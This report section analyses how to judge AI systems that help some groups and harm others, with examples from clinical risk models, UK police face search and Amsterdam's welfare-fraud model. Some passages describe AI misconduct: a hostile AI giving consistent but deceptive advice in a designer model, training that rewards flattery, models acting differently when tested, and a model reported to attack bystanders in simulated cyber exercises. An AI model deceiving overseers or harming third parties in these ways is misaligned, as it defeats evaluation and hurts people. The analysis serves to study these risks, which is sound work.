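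Exclusion may also do harm that the scores leave out. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a public consultation on medical AI, called exclusion the most pressing harm. They described the technology as something for a privileged few, and feared that people left out early would never catch up. Part of this fear is about worse outcomes, which the evaluator should include in group B's score under restriction. Group B may fall further behind if developers improve a system using data from its current users, and people without an AI assistant may lose work if employers come to expect everyone to have one.

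The size of loss that would change the choice depends on the rule. Suppose exclusion causes each member of group B to lose a few points and the other options cause no such loss. Under maximin, restriction is still chosen over the modified system until the loss reaches about 9 points. Under minimax regret, the choice switches to the modified system at a loss of just over 1 point, so an evaluator who uses this rule needs a fairly precise estimate of the harm from exclusion.

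Some people would object to excluding group B even if it left the group no worse off, because they see treating a group as unsuitable for a service as an insult. Egalitarian-equivalent welfare does not count this objection unless the insult lowers someone's outcome. An evaluator who accepts the objection has to treat it as a separate constraint, as with the objection to treating similar people differently in a random rollout.

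### Inequality within groups and across them

Zambrano's analysis does not use covariates, which are observed characteristics such as age or sex. It leaves open whether an evaluator should count only inequality among people with the same covariates, or also inequality between people with different covariates.

In the running example, the answer determines whether inequality aversion has any effect, because everyone in a group has the same outcome and all the inequality is between the groups. If an evaluator calculated an ee for each group and averaged them, weighted by group size, the scores in the bad state would equal the mean outcomes, 60 for deployment to all and 56 for the status quo. Deployment would dominate the status quo at every γ, despite halving group B's outcome.

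Recording more characteristics would make this problem worse. If every user had a unique combination of covariates, no group would contain any inequality, and the score would always equal the mean. A developer could then reduce the penalty for inequality just by collecting more data about people.

Counting inequality only within groups is reasonable when the difference between groups is not a concern, as when 80-year-olds have fewer years left to live than 20-year-olds. An evaluator who worries that a system will harm one group more than another has to count inequality across groups.

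The decision-maker must also choose whether to pick the best option for each group separately or the best combination for everyone. When the state is known, the two approaches agree, because the groups' contributions to the average of f(y) add up. Under uncertainty they can disagree. Suppose two groups of equal size are both at 50, and a system will raise one of them to 70 and lower the other to 42, but nobody knows which. If maximin is applied to each group separately, neither gets the system, because each group's worst outcome with it is 42, which is below 50. If maximin is applied to the whole population at γ = 2, both get it, because the ee is then 52.5 whichever group gains.

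Choosing for each group separately can also lead to a larger release. In the running example, suppose group A has the system and the developer can give it to a random share of group B. If the developer applies minimax regret to group B alone, it gives the system to 25% of that group, compared with the 19% found earlier for the two groups together. Including group A lowers the share for the same reason that counting non-users tipped the earlier choice towards the status quo.

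Prediction models also link groups, because developers often fit one model to everybody. Dominitz and Manski show that if such a model is misspecified, the largest regret for the population is not the sum of the largest regrets for each group, since the model may do the most damage to different groups in different states. Auditing each group separately therefore does not give the population-wide figure a planner needs.

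### Using race to make predictions

Developers can also use group membership to tailor a system's advice. People have long disagreed about whether medical algorithms should use race in this way. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) sets out the case for it.

Suppose that a treatment gives 100 points to a patient who would otherwise fall ill but takes 6 points from everyone who receives it, so it is worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 6%. Two groups of equal size have risks of 2% and 8%. A clinician who ignores group membership sees an average risk of 5% and treats nobody. A clinician who uses group membership treats the second group, whose members gain 2 points each on average, and still leaves the first group untreated. The average gain over all patients is 1 point. Manski and colleagues prove that the average gain from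 using group membership always equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by the average gain for those patients. This gain can be zero but not negative.

The result holds for any characteristic that helps predict illness, whether or not it causes the illness. The proof assumes that clinicians know the true risks, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to patients, and that one patient's care does not affect anyone else. Manski concluded in an earlier paper, *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that leaving out race would harm patients of all races. In the example it harms only one group, but real groups contain people with many combinations of other risk factors, so each probably includes some patients whose treatment would change.

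The gains may be small in practice. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated them for three diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They counted the benefit of intervening for one person who has the disease as one unit.

| Disease | Patients who get the same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people |
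|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Leaving out race made the predictions noticeably wrong for some groups, but few patients were close enough to the treatment threshold for this to change the decision. Those who were close had little to gain or lose, because the threshold is the point at which treatment is barely worthwhile. Coots and colleagues assumed that the predictions using race were accurate. They also could not retrain the models with substitutes for race. Doing so might have further reduced the benefit of including race.

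Using race makes more difference when treatment is scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could have statins, using race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533. But it would also move lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients down the queue, so the proof that no group loses would not apply. *Predictably unequal* draws an ethical distinction between using race to help a patient decide whether to take a statin and using it to decide who gets a donor organ, a loan or release from jail, where everyone wants the same result.

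The usual equation for kidney function included race, and critics worried that it overstated Black patients' kidney function and so made those patients less likely to get treatment or a place on the transplant list. A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. Manski and colleagues report warnings that this change could also hurt Black patients, for instance by leading doctors to reject more Black kidney donors or give lower doses of chemotherapy. A newer equation based on a different blood marker, cystatin, predicts well enough that adding race doesn't improve it, which avoids the dispute.

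Other critics doubt that race is a sound input at all. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) write in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms using race as a stand-in for biology have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They recommend accounting for social and environmental conditions, including structural racism. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests that race may be better used to audit a model for unfairness than to make its predictions. These objections are strongest where the records reflect unequal care in the past, so that clinicians do not know the true risks and the proof no longer guarantees a gain.

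Removing race from a model can make it look fairer while barely changing patients' expected utility. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. A version without race detected infections at more equal rates in Black and other children. It changed the advice for 34 of 112 Black children, newly recommending a catheter for 27 and no longer recommending one for 7. Average expected utility went from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference between the groups did not change significantly. The new version also had two extra predictors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing race. The utilities were based on the financial costs of care, which may be a poor measure of what a catheter is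 like for a small child.

Part of the disagreement is about goals. Manski and colleagues describe a patient who dislikes disparities so much that they would rather everyone got the worse of two treatments than be the only one to get the better one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

### Who belongs to which group

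Restriction works only if the developer can tell who is in group B. If the records list 10% of group B as members of group A, those people get the system by mistake, and the ee in the bad state falls from 60.9 to 59.1. Restriction still has a better worst case than the modified system until the error rate reaches about 29%, and than the status quo until about 38%. These figures ignore members of group A who are listed as group B and lose access. Race is particularly prone to such errors because different records may classify the same person differently. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) examines this problem in medical risk assessment.

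People also belong to several groups at once. A breast cancer model that works for women in general may not work for very young women or trans women, who are also rare in the data. Dividing users more finely can reveal such problems but soon leaves too few people in each group. Six yes-or-no characteristics create 64 groups, so a survey of 1,000 users would have an average of about 16 people in each. If 70% of a group that size did well, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, compared with 3 for the whole sample. Both figures assume that no outcomes are missing.

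Collecting more data on minorities helps, but someone has to classify them. An ethics committee member interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* called this a paradox, because the classification can lead to new forms of stigma.

A developer can avoid naming groups by having software flag individual cases that look unlike the training data or on which the model is unsure, and sending those to a person. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, review these methods and warn that they can fail in the same way as the model they are meant to check, in which case they give no protection to the people who need it most. They recommend keeping a human involved whenever the result directly affects a patient, and warn that automatic selection may repeatedly exclude members of already marginalised groups. Vandersluis and Savulescu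 share these doubts about reliability, and would delay the system for everyone if there were no workable way to exclude the people at risk.

An age limit is easier to define than most group boundaries, but companies still have to find out how old their users are. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats. If the company mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor is still exposed to whatever harm the rule was meant to prevent, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses the service.

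The law treats such restrictions differently depending on the characteristic. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids less favourable treatment because of race in healthcare and in the supply of goods and services, with no general exception for a protective purpose. The EU's 2004 directive on sex equality allows a service for one sex if the aim is legitimate and the restriction is appropriate and necessary, a test that a women-only breast cancer model could plausibly meet. Neither directive covers age. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act extends protection in health programmes to sex, age and disability. Vandersluis and Savulescu worry that such laws may lead developers to release a system to everyone or to nobody, even when a restriction would protect the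 group it excludes.

### When the AI's aims are unknown

Besides missing data, a designer may have another reason to limit a system's influence over some groups: not knowing whether it is trying to help or to cause harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this problem. The designer chooses which patient characteristics to show the AI, and the AI reports how they relate to the need for a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of each subgroup needs treatment, and can reject any report that contradicts this.

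That check is not enough. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the people who need treatment and an honest AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the smaller group again contains exactly those people, but a hostile AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and the average payoff is −0.6. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody gives 0. A designer who puts a weight of w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best case scores this use of the AI at 0.4 − w, which beats ignoring it only if w is below 0.4.

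The designer can also rely on the AI for only a few people. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. With several subgroups, a designer who is optimistic about the AI relies on it for all of them. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, they stop relying on the AI one subgroup at a time, starting where the share of people who need treatment is furthest from 50% and ending where it is closest.

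This order does not depend on how well off each subgroup is, because the designer adds up the payoffs. A designer averse to inequality would have a reason to withdraw earlier from a subgroup that was already badly off, since a wrong treatment there would reduce egalitarian-equivalent welfare more.

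## Modifying the system to move harm between groups

A developer who cannot or does not want to exclude group B can change how the system treats everyone. In the running example, the modification halves group A's gain and raises group B's worst outcome from 20 to 36. Developers can do this by moving a decision threshold, giving some training examples more weight than others, or training the model to do better for the group it serves worst. Each of these methods can reduce one group's harm by increasing another's.

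### Whose losses the training counts

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss for group g, and s_g that group's share of the population. Ordinary training minimises the average loss:

minimise over θ: sum over g of s_g L_g(θ)

Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

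minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

This method takes the maximum over groups in the data, so it does not guard against an unfavourable state of the world. At each step, the developer measures every group's loss, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and updates the model with the new weights. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied this to large neural networks in 2019 and found that it helped little by itself. Such networks can fit almost every training example, so every group's loss approaches zero during training, even if the model then performs poorly on new members of a small group. The method worked better once they limited how closely the network could fit the training data.

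Worst-group training also tolerates needless harm when one group is hard to predict. If no available model can get group B's loss below 0.4, group A's loss can rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the objective. A developer can avoid this by minimising regret per group:

minimise over θ: max over g of [L_g(θ) − L_g*]

Here L_g* is the lowest loss that any available model achieves for group g. Group A's regret would rise from 0 to 0.3 in the example, so the objective would reflect the harm. But the developer has to estimate L_g* for each group, which is difficult when a group is small.

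The developer could instead train the system to maximize egalitarian-equivalent welfare (ee), if it has an outcome score for each person. The table compares the objectives for four versions of a system whose outcomes are known.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Mean | ee at γ = 2 | Worst group's outcome | Largest regret of any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 30 | 66.0 | 57.7 | 30 | 16 |
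| 2 | 72 | 37 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 37 | 9 |
| 3 | 68 | 40 | 62.4 | 59.6 | 40 | 7 |
| 4 | 60 | 46 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 46 | 15 |

Version 1 is best by the mean, version 2 by egalitarian-equivalent welfare, version 3 by regret per group and version 4 by the worst-group objective. Each member of group A gets 8 points less under version 4 than under version 3, and each member of the much smaller group B gets 6 more. Version 3 becomes best by egalitarian-equivalent welfare at γ = 3, and version 4 does once γ is above about 4.2.

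The objectives differ in how much weight they effectively give group B. With group A at 70 and group B at 40, group B has 20% of the total weight under the mean, 43% under egalitarian-equivalent welfare at γ = 2, and 100% under the worst-group objective. If group B falls to 20, its weight under egalitarian-equivalent welfare rises to 75%.

The method in *Equality-minded treatment choice* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) learns from data which people should get a treatment, and it gives people more weight the lower they rank in the distribution of outcomes. One standard set of rank-based weights, derived from the Gini index of inequality, gives the bottom fifth of a population 36% of the weight. Group B would get that 36% whether it was at 40 or at 20, so falling further behind would not increase its weight. But unlike the ee's weights, rank-based weights do not depend on where the outcome scale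 has its zero.

### The threshold for police face search

A threshold is the easiest part of a system to change because changing it doesn't require retraining the model. British police can compare a face from, for example, CCTV footage with about 19 million custody photographs. The software scores each photograph for similarity and lists those that score above a threshold. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

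The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. In the table, a false match means that a search for someone who is not in the database still lists at least one person.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all searches | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women | False matches, white men |
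|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was almost a hundred times as high for Black women as for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and false matches for white women were very rare, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but created a gap in correct matches. The software then found 97.9% of them for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

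A false match harms the people in the database whose photographs come up, not the person in the search image. Most of those harmed belong to the same group as the person in the image, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4% when the laboratory gave equal weight to images from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. When it weighted the images by arrest numbers, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

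Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. As Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council and the Home Office refused to say what the threshold is now, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds over 99% of correct matches. In the laboratory's test, finding that many required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches were much more common for Black women.

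The police could keep the lower threshold, raise it, stop searching or change the software. False matches harm people in the database, while missed matches harm victims of crime and the wider public. The possible states differ in how often officers catch a false match before acting on it, and in how many of the candidate lists lost at the higher threshold contained the right person.

The second uncertainty is very large. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing a list, and anywhere from none to all of those lists may have included the person the police wanted. In the laboratory, even a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8 in every 100 correct matches. If real searches are similar, most of the lost lists contained only false matches, and the higher threshold did little damage. But the laboratory test used clear photographs. If blurred images from real cases score much lower, the police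 may have lost many correct matches.

Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), written by elected overseers of the police, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design. A later inspection found that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Officers' checks therefore sometimes fail, but nobody has published how often.

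As a rough estimate, if half of all searches are for someone in the database and the test results hold, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses about 36 correct matches per 1,000 searches and avoids about 14 false ones. Judged by averages, this is worthwhile if a false match, after officers' checks, does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a correct match does good. For searches with images of Black women, the change loses about 47 correct matches and avoids about 50 false ones, so a ratio of 0.9 is enough. For white men, it loses about 42 correct matches and avoids no false ones.

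Applying maximin requires knowing the total welfare under each threshold in its worst state. The worst state for the lower threshold is one in which checks often fail, and for the higher threshold it is one in which most of the lost lists held the right person. Minimax regret also requires the best welfare attainable in each state. The public record includes laboratory error rates, but not how often the wanted person is in the database, how many false matches survive the checks, or what happens to the people matched. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, aiming to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. Without the missing figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the balance is reasonable.

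New software might avoid the choice. The Home Office has bought an algorithm that, it says, police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that police would test it in operation in the coming months. But a finding of no significant difference can leave large gaps. The laboratory judged the differences at 0.85 in the old software not statistically significant, although the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. With so few volunteers, a test can miss differences that would matter over hundreds of thousands of searches.

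### Reweighting Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to move harm between groups by changing the training data for Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. An investigation can involve a request for bank records or an unannounced home visit, and it can delay payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, none of which were gender, nationality or age.

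Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model under four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
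| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

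To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between the flag and any characteristic correlated with nationality. In tests on earlier applications, the gap almost disappeared.

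Other gaps grew between the two nationality groups, in the share of flags that were wrong, and between parents and people without children, in how often the model wrongly flagged them. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed cases and the share of flags that are wrong all at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

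In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Chance may account for part of these differences. If half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would be within the range chance usually produces unless the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. The training data could also be responsible. Over half of its past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

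Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking out the right applications. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports better performance, fewer false alarms and an inconclusive analysis of bias. The pilot could not show which account is right, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening and there was nothing to compare it with.

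The city could have returned to caseworkers, kept the reweighted model, raised its threshold or, as some of the team wanted, spent another year testing. The affected groups included women, men, parents, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and many people belonged to several. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly. The main unknowns were whether the new biases were real and how many serious errors the model and the caseworkers each missed.

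In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. This decision resembles maximin, but it guards only against harm from the model. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, so the status quo had a bad worst case too. To compare the two using maximin, the city would need to know how much a wrongful investigation harms an applicant, and how much debt people build up when nobody catches an error in their application. The published figures give wrongful flags for one characteristic at a time and do not measure either harm.

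Applying minimax regret would also require estimating the possible gain from keeping the model. Before the pilot, the city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Dropping the model could cause large regret if the city's account of the pilot is right, because some of that gain may have been real, but little if Lighthouse Reports is right.

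### Levelling down

The city could also satisfy its fairness measure without helping anyone. The original model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants. Wrongly flagging another 4% of Dutch applicants would have made these shares equal by levelling down.

Levelling down always lowers the ee, because f rises with every person's outcome. If group B is at 40 and group A falls from 70 to 40, the groups become equal, but the ee at γ = 2 drops from 60.9 to 40. Taking something from group A can still raise the ee if group B gains enough in return. Starting again from 70 and 40, the ee rises if everyone in group A loses one point and everyone in group B gains at least 1.4 points.

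The worst-group objective stays at 40 when group A falls from 70 to 40, so it gives the developer no reason either to lower group A's outcome or to protect it. The developer can break such ties by choosing the version with the higher mean.

A parity constraint requires some rate to be equal across groups. If nothing will improve the worse-off group's rate, the constraint can require levelling down, which means making the better-off group's rate worse. In the face-search test, the laboratory counts a system as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups. With no threshold, every search for a person outside the database returns wrong candidates, so the false-match rate is 100% for every group. With a threshold of 0.9, the rate is zero for every group, so either setting would satisfy a constraint on that rate alone.

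Lowering one group's outcome sometimes helps another, as when applicants compete for the same jobs and an assistant gives some of them an advantage. Withdrawing the assistant then raises the outcomes of those who never had it, so the withdrawal is not levelling down. An evaluator who includes these effects in the scores can use egalitarian-equivalent welfare as usual.

### When the score becomes the training target

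Comparing finished systems by their egalitarian-equivalent welfare requires a reasonably accurate measure of people's outcomes. Training a model to raise that score requires a much better measure, because training favours any change that raises the measured score, whether or not it improves people's lives, as when OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update pleased users in tests.

Inequality aversion makes some of these errors more tempting. In the earlier case, half of group B is at 20 and everyone else is at 60, so the ee at γ = 2 is 50 and the mean is 56. If the people at 20 stop using the system and drop out of the data, both measures rise to 60, a gain of 10 points for the ee and 4 for the mean, although nobody is better off. Training a model on the ee of its current users, rather than the mean, would therefore give it a larger reward for driving away the people it serves worst. To prevent this,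 the developer can follow a fixed group of people and give those who leave a low score until their actual welfare is known.

Equalising the groups can also hide a real gap in harm if the labels are biased. Suppose a fraud model flags 200 people in each of two groups, and investigators label 60 flags in each group as wrongful. If they wrongly upheld another 30 flags in one group, the true figures are 90 and 60. Training that keeps the labelled figures equal preserves that gap. Amsterdam acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so its tests could not rule out such a gap.

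Scores built from gaps between groups can also reward levelling down. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) rated the fairness of eight language models on twelve datasets. They weighted each use by how much harm bias could do, giving 3 to severe cases such as medicine and hiring, 2 to moderate ones such as education, and 1 to mild ones such as summarising news. They describe these categories as partly subjective. One component of the score is the gap in accuracy on clinical questions when the patient's gender or ethnicity changes. A developer who trained a model on this component could raise the score by making the model less accurate for the patients it had served best.

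The study also shows how easily a composite score can mislead. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting by harm changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. But their published unweighted scores match the results on a single dataset, the stereotype test BBQ. In a plain average of all twelve published results, GPT-4.1 ranks fifth, as it does under the harm weights. Compared with that average, the weights only swap two pairs of models with almost equal scores.

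Even an unbiased measure tends to overestimate the version a developer chooses for its high score. Suppose twenty versions of a system all have a true ee of 60, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest estimate will be about 63.7 on average, by luck alone. Measuring the chosen version again on new people removes this error, but not the inflation that occurs when training has taught the model to raise scores through behavior such as flattery, which increases satisfaction ratings. To detect that, the developer needs a measure of people's outcomes that played no part in training, such as whether applicants got the benefits they were entitled to.

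## Where the welfare framing fails for learned systems

Even a good measure of people's outcomes is of little use if the system they get differs from the one the developer measured. Maximin and minimax regret start from a table of scores, and that table rests on five premises:

- the system stays the same after the evaluation
- one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system
- the decision maker can list the possible states in advance
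- behaviour in tests puts bounds on behaviour in use
- every harm fits on one scale that is comparable between people

Drugs and social programmes can also violate most of these premises. However, some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which a drug cannot do.

### Systems that change after release

Developers replace AI models every few months, and a new version may behave very differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which a model might attack people unconnected to its task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to them in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. A score for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. The developer can freeze the version it tested, which delays improvements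 and security fixes, or repeat the evaluation for every release, which may take longer than the time between releases.

Deployment also changes people. A loan can pay for training that raises someone's income, or it can leave them with a debt they cannot repay, and either way the lender's next batch of data will be different. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer fits a model to the current data, its release shifts the data, and the model no longer fits. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results from releasing it, then the error that matters is

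performative risk(θ) = average loss of model θ on the population D(θ)

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the same definition. θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the people. A developer cannot calculate this risk from old data, since D(θ) exists only after release.

The usual response is to keep retraining on the newest data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for certain well-behaved losses, retraining converges to a stable model, meaning one that fits the population it has produced, if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how much shifted data alter the next update, and γ how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. If the ratio is one half, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model. Large neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions,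 and a stable model can still do harm. Retraining the radiotherapy model described earlier would not change its decisions, because the patients who go untreated on its advice do die early, as it predicted.

Even if nobody responds to the model, retraining can go wrong when the developer sees outcomes only for the people the model accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model with one adjustable parameter separates 10% of applicants from the other 90%, though everyone would repay. The model starts out favouring the smaller group, so the lender sees only that group's loans, all of them repaid. Retraining then raises the predicted default risk for the other 90% as high as the model's settings allow. With full data, retraining would have set the parameter to zero, and the model would have treated the groups alike.

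The paper's remedy resembles Manski's treatment of missing outcomes. The developer sets lower and upper bounds on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains the model on a worst-case loss within those bounds. Retraining then stays within a limited distance of the stable model, and the limit is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or has narrower bounds. In lending simulations, the results nearly matched those of retraining with every outcome known. The method does not guarantee that the model converges, and its results depend on the quality of the bounds. A range from 0 to 1 is always valid but gives the loosest guarantee.

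People's responses can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. On past data, it has no reason to lend to anyone at or below 80%. But suppose that repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, and defaulting cuts it to 60%. In the second round, the lender earns an average of 0.5 from each borrower at 90% and turns away those at 60%. Each break-even loan therefore brings in an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the second round, while an applicant rejected in the first round brings in nothing.

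Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove a general version for a lender who weighs its own losses against those of the worse-off group. The result holds if accepting that group's applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. In that case, for any policy that gives fairness too little weight, some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and the group, and better for one of them, when each policy is judged on the population it produces. The researchers found the same result using real credit scores and an assumed rule for how scores respond.

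The theorem does not show that borrowers gain overall. In the example, one borrower in five defaults and loses access to credit. Valdrighi and colleagues also find that a lender judged on accuracy can do better after release because applicants have become less creditworthy. A falling error rate is therefore poor evidence that people are better off.

The decision table can accommodate all this if each state describes how people will respond to each option as well as how the system works on its first day. The ranges must then be wider, because data from before the release cannot show how people will respond. Some rankings will still hold. For example, restricting the system to group A beats the status quo as long as group A ends up above 60, after all updates and reactions, and group B does not fall. Antibiotics present a similar difficulty in medicine, because their widespread use breeds resistant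 bacteria, so conditions no longer match those in which researchers tested the drugs.

### When one person's outcome depends on other users

A trial on a few users can mislead if users compete with one another. Suppose 1,000 people bid for shifts on an online platform, which has a fixed number of shifts, enough to fill 30% of the hours they want. A developer offers an assistant that writes bids, and people who have it win shifts at twice the rate of people who do not. The assistant does not work in the first language of 200 of the 1,000 people, so at most 800 can use it.

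| Situation | Hours filled, users | Hours filled, non-users | Mean | ee at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | – | 30.0% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Trial with 100 users | 54.5% | 27.3% | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| Forecast for 800 users, based on the trial | 54.5% | 27.3% | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| Actual result with 800 users | 33.3% | 16.7% | 30.0 | 27.8 |

In the trial, 10% of people get the assistant, and it appears to double the work they get. Each person without it loses 2.7 points, which an evaluator could easily miss. An evaluator who expects the same figures after a full release forecasts that the egalitarian equivalent (ee) will rise from 30 to 45.5, but it falls to 27.8. The 800 users gain only 3.3 points each because they now compete mainly with one another, and the 200 others lose 13.3 each. Any rule that prefers a higher ee would therefore favour release based on the forecast, although it would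 reject release if given the true figures.

Competition also undermines the case for a partial rollout. Zambrano's formula for a split assumes that a person's outcome, with or without the system, doesn't depend on what share of people have it. If all 1,000 people could use the assistant, a full release would put everyone back at 30. Releasing it to half of them would put 500 people at 40 and 500 at 20, for an ee of 26.7. The split is therefore worse than releasing the assistant to everyone or to no one.

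Social programmes have the same problem. In a French study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-search help for young, educated jobseekers by varying the share offered it across 235 local labour markets. They found that people offered the help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who weren't offered it.

Varying the share across whole areas is the best remedy for AI systems too. It takes a lot of data, because people in the same area tend to have similar outcomes. If a trial covers 20 cities with 1,000 users each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between cities, the 20,000 users provide about as much information as 950 independent ones. Varying the share by area may also be impossible for a service whose users all compete in one online market.

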